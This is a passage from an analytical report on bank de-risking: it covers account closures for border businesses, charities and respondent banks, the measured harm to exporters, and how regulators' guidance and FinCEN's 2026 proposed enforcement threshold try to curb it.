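| Limited or did not offer accounts | This type of business was outside the bank's risk tolerance | 88% |
| Limited or did not offer accounts | This type of business attracted more regulatory oversight | 80% |
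| Limited or did not offer accounts | The bank could not manage the risk | 69% |

GAO's definition of de-risking excludes closures based on credible evidence of suspicious or illegal activity, which a bank may have if it has filed a report or has asked for documents and not received them. Refusing a type of business because it attracts examiners' attention is more troubling, since the reason has nothing to do with the individual customer, but GAO says only that this behaviour "could indicate" de-risking. Banks could give several reasons at once, and a small bank may also be unable to monitor a trade that attracts such attention.

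The figure also counts banks rather than customers, so a bank that closed one account in three years counts the same as one that closed thousands. Few banks told GAO how many accounts they had closed. In 2016, 15 banks closed 5,396 personal accounts at their border branches, and one very large bank closed 4,402 of them. Sixteen banks closed 901 business accounts. Most border banks closed some accounts over laundering risk, but most of their customers kept theirs. At the largest banks that supplied figures, closures affected less than half of one per cent of all accounts.

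Elsewhere in the country, an estimated 93 per cent of medium-sized banks and 95 per cent of large ones had also closed accounts for the same kind of reason, compared with 26 per cent of small banks. Seventy-five per cent of border banks and 70 per cent of other banks limited or refused accounts for money transmitters and similar businesses.

The banks' own explanations are stronger evidence of de-risking than the percentages. One told GAO that it had stopped serving such businesses because it wanted its regulator to think well of it. Another felt pressure to close accounts because of its examiners' particular concerns rather than its own assessment of risk. A third could have built a large business in a border town but stayed away because it thought a penalty for weak controls there, the large F of the previous section, might shut down the whole bank. A fourth refused wholesalers who exported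 used clothing to Mexico. Their customers crossed the border with cash to buy clothes by the pallet, and the bank couldn't determine where the cash had come from.

Many ordinary transactions near the border look like laundering. A produce importer in Arizona may wire money to a Mexican farmer, who immediately withdraws it in cash to pay labourers. One owner of a produce business told GAO that her bank had closed her account because of the amounts arriving from her affiliated company in Mexico. The bank would not reconsider, and she needed almost seven months and the help of bankers in several cities on both sides of the border to open another account. A man who ran a money services business in San Ysidro, California, had lost his account three times in 35 years. Regional banks took on some of the produce firms, while other customers paid higher fees or used currency exchanges. GAO heard these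 examples in five discussion groups in three towns, so they can't be used to estimate how often closures cause such problems.

GAO also examined whether money laundering risk led banks to close branches. Some towns lost most of their branches, including Calexico, California, which went from six to one between 2013 and 2016, but more than half the counties in the border region lost none. Border counties that lost branches had about 600 suspicious activity reports per billion dollars of deposits, compared with about 60 in those that did not.

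That tenfold gap could have many causes, so GAO built a statistical model covering every US county with a bank branch. The model predicted whether a county would lose a branch in the following year. Other things being equal:

- a county with 200 reports per billion dollars of deposits was about 8 percentage points more likely to lose one than a county with no reports
- a county that the government had designated a centre of drug trafficking was about 11 points more likely to lose one than a county without that label
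- the most urban counties were about 22 points more likely to lose one than the most rural

Younger and richer counties also lost more branches, as you would expect if customers there had switched to banking by phone. GAO concluded that these factors mattered most nationally, and that laundering risk probably mattered relatively more along the border, where banks filed far more reports.

The model doesn't establish whether regulation caused the closures. A high number of reports may mean that banks spend a lot on compliance, or that a county has a lot of crime, which could drive a bank away even without regulatory pressure. GAO also asked representatives of ten border banks why they had closed branches. Six said that compliance played no part, and four said its cost could be one factor. Most gave the branch's financial performance as a leading reason, but that performance already includes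 the cost of compliance, so their answers don't settle the argument over profit and regulation either.

### Charities working abroad

A charity that sends money to Syria or Gaza looks risky to a bank because it operates near armed groups, pays partners the bank has never heard of, and may need to pay them in cash. FATF described non-profit organisations as "particularly vulnerable" to terrorist abuse until it revised that wording in 2016. Banks also fear breaking sanctions, although governments have since exempted much humanitarian work.

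The best American survey is *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017), by Eckert, Guinane and Hall, for the Charity & Security Network, a group that campaigns on the issue. It covered a random sample of non-profits that work abroad, of which 305 took part. Two-thirds had had difficulty with banks, and 15 per cent had it constantly or regularly. The most common problem was delayed transfers, which affected 37 per cent. About a third reported higher fees, and about a quarter unusual demands for documents. Only 6 per cent had lost an account, and 10 per cent had been unable to open one.

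The "two-thirds of charities" figure is therefore a poor guide to how many have been debanked. Most kept their accounts but got worse service, which a survey limited to closures would miss. Delays can matter a great deal to an organisation buying winter fuel or paying nurses. But the survey does not show how many delays were unjustified, since a bank also causes a delay when it stops a transfer to a war zone to ask a reasonable question.

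GAO came closer to measuring the harm in a separate review, published in September 2018, of 18 humanitarian projects funded by the US government. Seven of the 18 organisations running them had banking problems on the project reviewed. One said the problems had damaged its project, and two more said the problems could have damaged theirs. But 15 of the 18 had faced such problems somewhere in the world over the previous five years. These were established organisations with government contracts, and a small charity run by volunteers would probably have found it harder to argue with a bank.

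British surveys are weaker evidence. The Charity Finance Group, a membership body for charity finance staff, reported in 2018 that 79 per cent of the charities it surveyed had trouble getting or using ordinary banking services. Only a few dozen charities replied, and those with a grievance had more reason to. Britain's charity regulators relied on a larger, newer survey when they wrote jointly to the banks in February 2024. About four in ten charities in that survey reported problems with their bank over the previous year. It covered charities of every kind, including village halls struggling to change the names on an account, so its figure doesn't measure how many charities banks treated as a terrorism risk.

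Muslim charities have complained the most, and a 2014 case shows why they suspect religious discrimination. Less than two years into its American settlement, HSBC told the Finsbury Park Mosque in London, the aid charity Ummah Welfare Trust and a think tank called the Cordoba Foundation that it was closing their accounts. The letters said that serving them now fell outside the bank's "risk appetite" and identified no wrongdoing. HSBC denied that religion played any part and said it was reviewing customers across its business.

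The mosque later discovered that World-Check, a database banks use to screen customers, listed it under terrorism. A preacher who supported terrorism controlled the mosque until the early 2000s, but new trustees took over in 2005. The mosque sued the database's owner, Thomson Reuters, which apologised and paid £10,000 in damages in 2017. HSBC never confirmed that it had relied on the entry. If it did, a lawful customer lost its account because of out-of-date information that it had no chance to correct.

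Three cases are too few to show that banks treat Muslim charities worse than other charities doing similar work in the same places. The comparison is hard to make because Muslim charities are more likely to work in countries that banks consider dangerous. A bank with no prejudice might close a disproportionate number of their accounts by avoiding those countries.

Charities that lose an account usually look for another bank, and some use money transmitters instead. In the survey by Eckert, Guinane and Hall, 42 per cent said they carried cash when they could not send money through a bank.

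### Banks in poor and small countries

Banks can lose their accounts too. Suppose a shopkeeper in Belize wants to pay a supplier in Ohio. The shopkeeper's bank, called the respondent, has no direct link to the American payment system, so it keeps dollars in an account at a correspondent bank in New York, which makes the payment. If the New York bank closes that account, every customer of the Belizean bank who needs to pay or receive dollars needs another way to do so.

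The New York bank knows its respondent but has never met the shopkeeper. If the respondent also serves a money transmitter, the person who sent the money is another step away. Bankers call this the problem of the customer's customer. The New York bank can ask about these people, but the staff time may cost more than the account earns. Otherwise, it can drop the respondent or let the respondent know which kinds of customer it doesn't want.

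A respondent that takes the hint may have a stronger reason to refuse those customers than its own regulator has ever given it. Suppose a small bank earns $3,000 a year from a transmitter and $10 million a year from all its foreign payments. If keeping the transmitter adds more than about a 1 in 3,300 chance of losing that $10 million within the year, the bank is better off dropping it, even if the transmitter is lawful and the local regulator wants it to have an account. An American penalty can thus lead a bank to close an account in a country where American regulators have no authority over local banks, and that bank may know nothing about the customer except its line of business.

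Correspondent banks withdrew faster after 2014, when BNP Paribas agreed to pay its penalty of almost $9 billion. BNP had set aside only $1.1 billion, according to *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023). The US Department of Justice also made clear that it could prosecute over any transaction, anywhere, that threatened the integrity of the American financial system. Five banks held 92 per cent of American trade finance claims, so a respondent bank that lost one correspondent had few others to approach.

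Researchers count these relationships from the messages banks send over SWIFT, the network that carries payment instructions. The count covers banks that exchange messages in each "corridor", meaning payments from one particular country to another, so a bank that works in ten corridors counts ten times (Rice, von Peter and Boar, *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, 2020). The total fell by about a quarter from 2011 to 2020, according to official data relayed by WOCCU, an association of credit unions. Trade Treasury Payments' *Engineering resilience* (2026) reports about the same fall from 2011 to 2022 and a slower decline through 2024 and 2025.

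Between 2011 and 2017, the number of active correspondent banks fell by 9.3 per cent in Northern America and by 27.6 per cent in the rest of the Americas, according to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. Most other regions lost between 15.5 and 19 per cent.

In 2020 the number of correspondent relationships fell by 4 per cent, but payments kept growing, by 2 per cent in number and 7 per cent in value. A smaller network can carry more money if the remaining banks are larger, and some of the closed accounts were presumably hardly used, so losing a quarter of relationships does not mean that access fell by a quarter. But a country with only a few correspondents can lose nearly all of them without much effect on the world total.

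Belize came close to that. By the spring of 2016, only two of its nine banks still had correspondents offering full service, and those two held 27 per cent of the banking system's assets, according to *The Withdrawal of Correspondent Banking Relationships* (2016), an International Monetary Fund paper by Erbenová and colleagues. Even the country's central bank had lost correspondents. Belizean banks later found replacements, often at a higher price and for a narrower range of services. Belize's offshore financial industry gave correspondents real grounds for concern, but families receiving money from relatives abroad used the same banks as the offshore companies.

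### What happened to exporters

The clearest measurement of the damage comes from Borchert and colleagues, who studied exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey between 2011 and 2020. These countries are much less fragile than Somalia or Belize. An exporter needs a correspondent bank to receive foreign payments. It may also need one for a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay once the seller has shipped the goods, which lets a buyer and seller who don't trust each other do business.

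The researchers asked 23 banks in these countries when they had lost correspondents, then matched the banks' branches with exporters in the same village, town or city. A firm counted as affected once any bank with a branch there had lost a correspondent. The researchers paired each affected firm with an unaffected one in the same country and industry that had similar exports, assets and productivity, which left 23,751 firms. They compared how the two groups changed over time.

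Firms in affected places were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export in the year of the loss, and 35.2 points less likely four years later. After two years their export revenue was 53 per cent lower than the comparison firms', a figure that includes firms that had stopped exporting. Some firms sold more at home, but not enough to make up the difference, so total revenue fell. Affected firms employed 3.3 per cent fewer people than the comparison firms within a year, and 11.8 per cent fewer after four years.

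These effects are very large, given that the firms' banks lost the accounts, not the firms themselves. The team revised the study in 2024, and two of its members described the new results in a column, IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024). The revised version compares firms by whether their main bank lost a correspondent, instead of by location. Affected firms' likelihood of exporting fell by 5.2 percentage points at first and by 19.8 after four years, when their export revenue was 57 per cent lower. Smaller and younger firms suffered most, and some closed. The final version, *Broken Relationships* by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, is forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*.

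The fall in the likelihood of exporting is much smaller in the newer version, so the 35-point estimate deserves caution. The fall in export revenue is large in both. The main question is whether the affected firms would have struggled anyway. The researchers compared Turkish firms with other Turkish firms, so national crises such as the 2016 coup attempt and the 2018 currency crisis should have hit both groups. They also allowed for the financial strength of local banks. In the 2023 version, the researchers found no sign with their main statistical method that the two groups were diverging beforehand, but they found a small difference with a second method. Only 23 banks supplied the information on lost correspondents, so unrelated trouble at one or two large ones could have affected the results.

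Trade figures for 17 emerging European economies suggest that competitors in the same country did not simply pick up the trade these firms lost. After the United States tightened enforcement in 2014, export growth was on average 8 percentage points lower in countries that lost many correspondents than in countries that lost few or none. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is less reliable than the one between firms. UNCTAD's *Correspondent banking relationships and trade* (2024), a brief from the UN's trade and development body, reports a similar pattern among the poorest countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states, where those that lost more correspondents had larger falls in export growth. That is a correlation, and weak trade could itself lead correspondents to leave.

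A separate survey in 2019 asked local banks why their correspondent banks had left. Of the 131 banks invited, 91 completed it, from 28 countries. The most common answer, from 37 per cent, was that the local bank did not bring in enough business to justify the extra checks. Another 32 per cent blamed stricter enforcement of the rules on money laundering and terrorist financing, and only 3 per cent mentioned weaker demand from their own customers. These are the opinions of banks that lost correspondents, and few of them would volunteer that their own controls were poor.

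The study does not show that the correspondent banks were wrong to leave, and some respondent banks may well have been careless about crime. But the exporters were harmed whether or not their bank had been careless, and correspondents could cut them off without finding out whether the exporters were honest.

### Why nobody can count the wrongful refusals

Nobody knows how many of the customers in any of these groups were lawful. To find out, a researcher would have to take a random sample of closed accounts, read the banks' files and decide whether each customer had presented a risk the bank could have managed. Those files include suspicious activity reports, which banks must keep secret, and the customers often don't know why they were dropped. Britain has figures on closures, but they include criminals' accounts, and its figures on complaints leave out customers who gave up without complaining.

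Suspicious activity reports can make wrongful account closures hard to detect. Three of the 19 border banks GAO interviewed generally closed an account automatically after one to four reports, depending on the bank. Some banks also admitted filing reports on activity they did not think was suspicious, to avoid criticism from examiners. A lawful customer could therefore lose an account because of a report the bank filed to protect itself. In a survey, that closure would look like a response to suspicious activity and probably not count as de-risking.

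Pressure from regulators is just as hard to document. From January 2015 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the main US bank regulators, required its examiners to record every case in which they recommended or ordered that a bank close an account. By December 2017 they had recorded none. Yet bankers were telling GAO that they closed accounts because of their examiners' concerns. The bankers may have been making excuses, or examiners may have led banks to close accounts just by asking pointed questions about customers.

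Researchers can more easily trace some of the money. Money transmitters and charities reported carrying cash. Borchert and colleagues found that banks from other countries only partly replaced the American and German correspondents that had left, and that payments still made through banks sometimes passed through longer and more expensive chains. Russian and Austrian banks in particular took on more of the business, according to *Withdrawal of Correspondent Banks Slows Down European Emerging Markets*, a summary from ZEW, a German research institute where two of the study's authors worked.

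Cash is harder to trace than a bank transfer, and a long chain of intermediaries makes it harder for each bank to see who is paying whom. GAO warned that this made laundering and terrorist financing easier, especially in countries such as Somalia. In March 2018 it recommended that the Treasury assess how far remittances to fragile countries had moved outside the banks, and whether this was making crime harder to detect. The Treasury did not comment on the recommendation when GAO asked it to.

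## Official guidance to judge customers case by case, and how far it worked

Many banks said they were closing accounts to satisfy their regulators, but the regulators said they had not asked them to. From 2014, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the main British and American agencies issued statements telling banks to judge each customer separately. The statements did not change the law, and banks kept turning away whole classes of customers.

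### What FATF told banks

FATF (2014) published its main statement on 23 October, a few months after BNP Paribas agreed to pay its penalty. It set out the rule described earlier, that banks are required to end customer relationships only case by case. Before dropping an entire class of customers, a bank must seriously consider each customer's risk and what could reduce it. But FATF left the final decision to banks, so a bank that examined every money transmitter on its books and then refused them all, one at a time, would be following this advice.

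FATF also tried to make banks less afraid. It said that the risk-based approach does not imply "zero failure", in effect accepting that some criminal money will get through a well-run bank. It said the recent penalties involved "extremely egregious cases" in which banks had deliberately broken the law, some for more than a decade. A bank that believed this could lower its estimate of q, the chance that missing a criminal will lead to a penalty.

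The statement left open what would happen to a bank that made an honest mistake. The following October, FATF (2015) told supervisors that they should respond to a failure in proportion to its nature. A careful bank could therefore hope for a milder punishment, but FATF did not promise that it would go unpunished. FATF also made an exception for fixed rules such as targeted financial sanctions, which freeze the assets of named people and groups. A bank can't excuse a payment to a listed terrorist by showing that it assessed the risk sensibly. Banks that serve charities in Syria or money transmitters in Somalia worry about making such a payment, so FATF's reassurance was weakest for some of the customers who most needed it.

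Correspondent banks worried more specifically about how much they had to know about their customers' customers. In a statement that June, FATF (2015) said that a correspondent must look into the respondent bank's business, reputation, controls and quality of supervision, but does not normally have to check the respondent's own customers. The New York bank in the earlier example would have to study the bank in Belize, but not the shopkeeper who banks there. The industry welcomed this and asked for more detail, and FATF published full guidance in October 2016. According to the FSB, the guidance confirmed that correspondents need not check each of a respondent's customers, and added that some respondents are much less risky than others.

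But the June statement allowed for exceptions in "high risk scenarios". A correspondent bank that isn't sure whether Belize counts as high risk still has a reason to check more than it must, or to stop serving banks there.

### British and American regulators

Banks answer to national regulators, not to FATF, so it mattered whether those regulators agreed with it. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said that banks should rarely need to turn a customer away solely because of anti-money-laundering requirements. It added that it now considers whether a firm's de-risking could raise consumer protection or competition issues. This suggested that banks might face consequences for refusing customers, but the FCA also said that choosing customers was ultimately a commercial decision for the bank. The European Banking Authority later gave similar advice in an opinion and guidelines.

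FinCEN (2014) issued the most practical American statement on 10 November, about money services businesses such as money transmitters, cheque cashers and currency dealers. It said that a bank should understand such a customer's business model and the general nature of its clientele, but does not need to know its individual customers. It added that the law does not make the bank the industry's "de facto regulator" and that no bank can detect every illicit transaction. FinCEN also criticised American banks for telling foreign banks not to process payments for any money services business.

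Nine days later, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its own bulletin, *Banking Money Services Businesses* (2014). The OCC said that it does not generally direct banks to open, close or maintain individual accounts, and does not encourage them to drop whole categories of customers. A bank could conclude that the OCC would not make it close or keep a money transmitter's account.

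FinCEN had tried this before. American Banker's *Banks Face No-Win Scenario on AML De-Risking* reports that banks had begun cutting off money services businesses about a decade earlier, and that FinCEN responded in 2005 with a statement about the value of those businesses' services. Any improvement the statement brought did not last.

### What happened to accounts afterwards

Merchants Bank of California dropped its Somali money transmitters three months after the bulletin from the OCC, its own regulator. GAO later surveyed banks about the years 2014 to 2016. Of the 86 respondents with money transmitters as customers, 40 said they had closed at least one transmitter's account for reasons related to money laundering. More than two-thirds of that period came after the guidance, but a single figure for all three years can't show whether closures then rose or fell.

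The guidance does not seem to have helped charities much. In the 2017 survey described earlier, about two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad reported difficulties with banks. Just Security's *Treasury is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-risking* reports that 62.5 per cent of non-profits faced obstacles in 2020. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but they do not indicate a large improvement. The same article reports that by 2023 Somali-American money transmitters were relying mainly on cash couriers.

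The number of correspondent relationships also kept falling after FATF's first statement and after its 2016 guidance. FATF's *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences* (2021) conceded that de-risking remained a challenge for many sectors despite FATF's efforts. In December 2021, GAO reported that some banks were still refusing or restricting services to money transmitters and charities to limit their own legal risk.

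The guidance may still have had some effect despite these figures. Banks received it at about the time of BNP's penalty, which gave them a strong reason to leave risky business, and they might have closed more accounts without the guidance. In GAO's survey, 46 of the 86 banks did not report closing any transmitter's account over laundering risk. The loss of correspondent relationships had slowed by 2024 and 2025, perhaps because banks had learned to apply the guidance or had already ended their least profitable relationships.

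The guidance also allows some of the closures, such as those at Merchants Bank, whose own controls were failing. GAO's count of 40 banks includes any that dropped only one money transmitter and had good cause.

FATF offers another defence in the 2021 paper. It found, as the Treasury later did, that profitability was the main driver of de-risking. If that is right, no statement about anti-money-laundering rules could have stopped most of the closures. FATF has an interest in this conclusion because it writes the standards, and it concedes that it is unclear how much the rules contributed.

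So the numbers are consistent with the guidance having helped a little or not at all. Banks' and examiners' accounts of their work are better evidence that the guidance had only a small effect.

### Why a bank could accept the guidance and still refuse

Guidance can change a bank's decision without any change in the law. In the earlier worked example, a bank that spends $3,000 to review each customer loses $500 per customer and refuses the whole trade. Suppose FinCEN's statement persuades the bank that it can skip some checks on its customers' own clientele. If that cuts the cost of a review to $2,400 and the review still catches just as many criminals, the bank makes $100 per customer and serves the trade.

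But the bank must also believe that its examiner will accept the cheaper review. If it thinks the cheaper review raises the chance of a penalty from 5 to 7 per cent, the expected penalty rises from $500 to $700 per customer. The bank would then lose $100 on each customer, so it refuses them all, as before.

Banks had good reason to doubt their examiners. In December 2019, five years after FinCEN's statement, GAO reported that some federal examiners were unclear about how much checking to expect from banks that served money transmitters. Pasquali, in *Guidance Vacuum Frays Ties Between Banks and MSBs, Fuels De-risking*, adds that dozens of examiners told GAO they could not find, in the federal guidance or their own manual, the processes they could "reasonably" expect a bank to use to identify risky money services businesses and monitor their accounts. A bank that did only what FinCEN described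 therefore could not be sure its next examiner would accept it as enough.

Examiners also have incentives much like those of the banks. As Just Security points out, an examiner faces negative consequences if a bank handles criminal money and none if the bank turns customers away. Many banks have alleged that examiners sometimes openly discouraged them from keeping transmitters, charities or foreign banks as customers. The agencies denied for years that examiners played any part in de-risking, but they acknowledge that examiners often concentrate their questions on these accounts. A banker who has to answer many questions about one small customer may decide that the account isn't worth having, even if the examiner never suggests closing it. The American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal reports that in 2021 GAO was still describing "heightened" regulatory scrutiny of banks with such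 customers.

The statements also did not change the penalties. FATF could describe past cases as egregious, but it had no power over what American prosecutors did next. FinCEN said banks with an appropriate risk-based programme would be "well-positioned" to manage these accounts, but it did not promise to spare them a penalty if a customer turned out to be a criminal.

Banks still risked little by refusing customers. No British or American regulator appears to have penalised a bank in the years after 2014 for ignoring the advice to judge customers individually. A money transmitter could not sue for an account on the basis of FinCEN's statement, because the statement gave it no rights. When Somali Americans warned in 2012 that they were losing the means to send money home during a famine, the Treasury answered that it had no authority to make banks serve anyone and that no agency had required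 the closures. Both points were correct, but the closures went ahead. According to Just Security, the Treasury for years treated closures as a matter for banks and their customers, while banks referred enquiries back to the Treasury.

A bank also decides for itself whether it can manage a risk, and the FCA tells it to refuse the customer if it does not believe it can. If every bank in a country examines a Somali money transmitter and honestly concludes that the risk is more than it can manage, they have all followed the guidance and the transmitter still has no account. Guidance on how to assess customers can't solve this problem, which Just Security considers arguably more serious than indiscriminate closures. Just Security argues that governments should share the risk with banks in such cases.

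### The Treasury's 2023 strategy

The Treasury's De-risking Strategy made twelve recommendations, which Money Laundering Watch's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023) lists in full. Several concern the government's own conduct. The Treasury wanted consistent expectations from supervisors, training for examiners on the effects of de-risking, and a rule requiring banks' anti-money-laundering programmes to be effective and risk-based. It also proposed to review the rules for money services businesses and make humanitarian payments less burdensome to process. It planned to study how much notice banks give charities and money services businesses before closing their accounts, and to count how many banking relationships these customers gain or lose.

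One idea was for small countries in the same region to send their payments through a single institution. Their combined business might justify a correspondent bank's checks even if no single country's business would. Just Security reports that the Treasury was considering publicly chartered corporations for this purpose.

The strategy went further than the 2014 statements in treating bank examinations as a possible cause of de-risking. But none of its twelve recommendations rewarded or penalized a bank for keeping or refusing a customer, although Rosenberg listed "better incentives" among them when she presented the strategy. The Treasury did not expect any single recommendation to be transformative.

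The Treasury also planned regulations on which kinds of financial crime banks should treat as priorities. Davis Polk pointed out that these would save a bank money only if examiners let it spend less on everything else. If examiners expected more work on the priorities and the same amount on the rest, compliance would cost more, and banks would be under more pressure to drop customers.

The government has acted on some of this. Alvarez & Marsal's *US Policy Landscape on De-Risking and Debanking* (2026), a consultancy's overview, reports that FinCEN has proposed rules for risk-based programmes that take financial inclusion into account. The next section covers a 2026 FinCEN proposal on enforcement. The Treasury does not appear to have published a regular count of relationships gained and lost, which would have made the other measures much easier to judge.

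The biggest change in bank supervision since the strategy came from a separate order by President Trump, who in August 2025 told regulators to stop banks from refusing customers over their politics, religion or lawful business activities. The OCC removed references to "reputation risk" from its guidance, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation planned a rule to stop examiners from pressing banks to close accounts on such grounds. These changes gave banks a stronger reason to worry about refusing customers than they had in 2014. Alvarez & Marsal now advises banks to record their reasons for each refusal, and warns that regulators may no longer accept the common practice of automatically closing an account after several suspicious activity reports.

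### How FATF changed its own standards

FATF's 2021 review found that its standards required countries to insist on extra checks where risk was high, but made simpler checks optional where it was low and attached conditions and warnings to that option. FATF accepted that this may have deterred governments and banks from using simpler checks. When its assessors graded countries on preventing terrorist abuse of charities, they also did not consistently ask whether the controls disrupted legitimate charitable work. A government could therefore do well in that part of the assessment even if its controls made it very hard for honest charities to operate.

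FATF then began to amend the standards. In 2023 it revised its recommendation on charities to discourage governments from applying disproportionate controls, as its *Mitigating Unintended Consequences* explains. In February 2025 it changed Recommendation 1, which contains the risk-based approach (FATF 2025). Countries must now allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower. Supervisors must take account of what a bank already does to reduce its risks, so that they don't push it into "overcompliance".

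Banks are only required to consider varying their checks according to risk, and the South African interviews suggest that many will not use simpler checks just because the law permits them. The new duty on supervisors may matter more, because banks fear how supervisors will react. FATF revised its assessment method to match in June 2025. If assessors apply it firmly, a country could get a worse grade for supervising its banks too harshly, which would give governments a reason to restrain their examiners.

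Simpler checks mostly help low-risk people who lack the usual documents, whereas banks de-risk customers they consider dangerous. FATF's June 2025 guidance includes examples of both. In Sweden, the bankers' association and the migration agency set up an online process through which the agency confirms asylum seekers' identities so they can open accounts.

Banks in Singapore offer limited accounts to higher-risk customers whom banks elsewhere might refuse, such as people who have committed serious financial crimes. These accounts meet basic banking needs, and the bank monitors them more closely than usual. Banks must also document their risk assessments and have a clear process for reviewing rejections and closures.

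CGAP, a research partnership that works on access to finance for poor people, observed in its paper *FATF's Revised Inclusion Guidance* that the revised guidance did not explain how to avoid excessive caution over mandatory rules, such as those on wire transfers and sanctions. FATF had also made an exception for such rules in 2015.

In 2025, FATF also created a procedure for reporting cases where governments misuse its standards against charities. Charities cannot submit complaints directly, according to the Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *Key Outcomes from the June 2025 FATF Plenary Impacting Civil Society*.

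In 2026 FATF focused mostly on fraud. In the *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force* (2026), ministers from its member governments made fraud their main concern and committed in general terms to the risk-based approach. Pressure to stop fraud may make banks warier of unusual customers, but it is too early to tell.

In June, however, FATF (2026) changed its recommendation on terrorism-related sanctions to exempt money and goods needed for humanitarian aid and basic human needs. The UN Security Council had first adopted that exemption in 2022. Once a country writes it into law, handling a covered aid payment no longer breaks the sanctions rule that banks feared violating. This protects banks more firmly than advice to assess the risk carefully.

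At its October meeting, FATF repeated that it does not require extra checks on every customer with a link to a country on its "grey list" of places under increased monitoring, as National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* explains. It also said that the stricter controls it wants for Myanmar should not disrupt aid, legitimate charities or remittances. At the same meeting, FATF adopted its evaluation of the United States, which it will publish in December, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. That evaluation may be an early sign of whether assessors have begun to count excessive caution against a country.

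## Limiting what is punished: enforcement thresholds, safe harbours and exemptions

A bank that followed FinCEN's 2014 advice on money transmitters could still face a penalty if one of those customers turned out to be a criminal. Governments have also tried to change what they punish. Some of these measures protect a bank that keeps a risky but lawful customer, while others protect it only when it reports such a customer.

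### The rule FinCEN proposed in 2026

FinCEN (2026) proposed in April to rewrite the rule that requires each bank to run an anti-money-laundering programme, which is its system of policies, checks, testing and training. The proposal would separate the duty to establish a programme, which means designing it properly, from the duty to maintain it, which means carrying out that design "in all material respects".

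To establish a programme, a bank needs:

- policies, procedures and controls that reflect its own risks and are "reasonably designed" to comply with the law
- independent testing
- a person in the United States who is responsible for the programme
- continuing training for staff

A bank that has designed an adequate programme would face enforcement or significant supervisory action over it only for a "significant or systemic failure" to implement it. This protection would not cover a bank that never designed one.

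Suppose a bank's policy is to ask every money transmitter for its state licence. If one employee forgets once, FinCEN could not fine the bank under the programme rule. If no branch has asked for years, FinCEN probably could. If the bank serves dozens of transmitters but has no policy on checking them, FinCEN could treat that as a design failure, which the threshold doesn't cover.

The threshold would cover more than fines. FinCEN defines an "enforcement action" to include an informal agreement to fix a problem, and a "significant supervisory action" to include written findings that call for major changes to a bank's programme.

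FinCEN also accepts that a bank can't detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, and that a programme can be effective without preventing every minor misuse. It said much the same in 2014. But the new rule would define an effective programme as one that a bank has established and maintained, so failing to catch a launderer would not by itself put the bank in breach.

In the previous section's example, a bank could cut the cost of a review to $2,400 but refused the whole trade because it feared that examiners would fault the cheaper review. Suppose that, with a threshold in place, the bank puts the chance of a penalty for each missed criminal at 2 per cent instead of 7. Its expected penalty falls from $700 to $200 per customer, which turns a loss of $100 into a profit of $400. But if the chance stayed at 2 per cent even for a bank that reviewed nobody, the bank would make more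 by skipping the reviews. It would serve all ten criminals and expect to lose $2,000 per customer in penalties, but would still make a profit of $1,000 per customer. So the threshold encourages careful service only if a bank that skips its reviews loses the protection.

FinCEN tries to deal with this by ruling out "paper programmes" that formally meet the requirements but achieve nothing. Examiners would check whether a bank allocates its staff and money as its programme sets out. If a bank learned from its own testing that a type of customer was high-risk but kept treating it as low-risk, its programme would not be reasonably designed.

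The proposal would also require an agency such as the OCC to send FinCEN its evidence at least 30 days before taking significant supervisory action under powers that FinCEN has delegated to it, unless an unsafe practice required faster action. The agency would have to consider FinCEN's views but could reject them. FinCEN's director would have to weigh several factors that Congress set out in 2021, including the goal of extending banking to people with little access to it and helping remittances flow, while keeping criminals out. The director would therefore have a reason to consider excluded customers, but only once an agency planned to act against a bank for being too lax.

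### What the proposal leaves uncertain

The threshold has several gaps that would worry a nervous compliance officer. A programme that was well designed when the bank adopted it may stop counting as "established" if the bank doesn't update it after its risks change significantly. An examiner could therefore present a lapse as a design failure, and the bank would lose the threshold's protection. The threshold also applies only to the programme rule. It doesn't affect criminal prosecution, and the Justice Department brought the HSBC and BNP Paribas cases that frightened the industry.

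Examiners' informal comments don't count as significant supervisory action. FinCEN also says that examiners should not replace a bank's judgement with their own, which directly addresses the complaints bankers made to GAO. But it lists examiners' informal comments among the ways a bank might learn that its programme isn't working, and warns that a bank which ignores such signs risks formal action, so an examiner's pointed questions about a money transmitter would still worry the bank.

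In the explanation published with the rule, FinCEN says it hopes the rule will reduce account closures. It also says there that banks should base decisions to close accounts on legitimate risks and the relevant facts, and it encourages them to manage customers case by case. But the text that would bind banks doesn't mention closures, so a bank could drop every money transmitter it serves without violating the rule.

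Many commenters on the proposal wanted clearer terms, though for opposite reasons. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, asked FinCEN for clear, fixed standards so that firms could safely rebuild their programmes around them. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, warned that judging whether a programme is "effective" may be more subjective than applying the existing benchmarks and may give regulators more discretion. If so, the proposal could increase the uncertainty that leads banks to do more than the law requires.

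Transparency International U.S. (2026), an anti-corruption group, proposed a definition that would cover any failure, or combination of failures, that materially impairs a bank's ability to identify or report illicit money, even if the problem affects only one high-risk group of customers. This is clearer than FinCEN's wording, but it would protect a bank less in its dealings with money transmitters than with ordinary depositors. The group also wanted FinCEN to state that avoiding debanking doesn't require a bank to keep customers whose risks it can't reasonably manage. It agreed that banks should not automatically turn away foreign officials or offshore companies.

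State regulators, through their association CSBS, supported judging a programme's design separately from its implementation, but wanted consultation with FinCEN to be optional.

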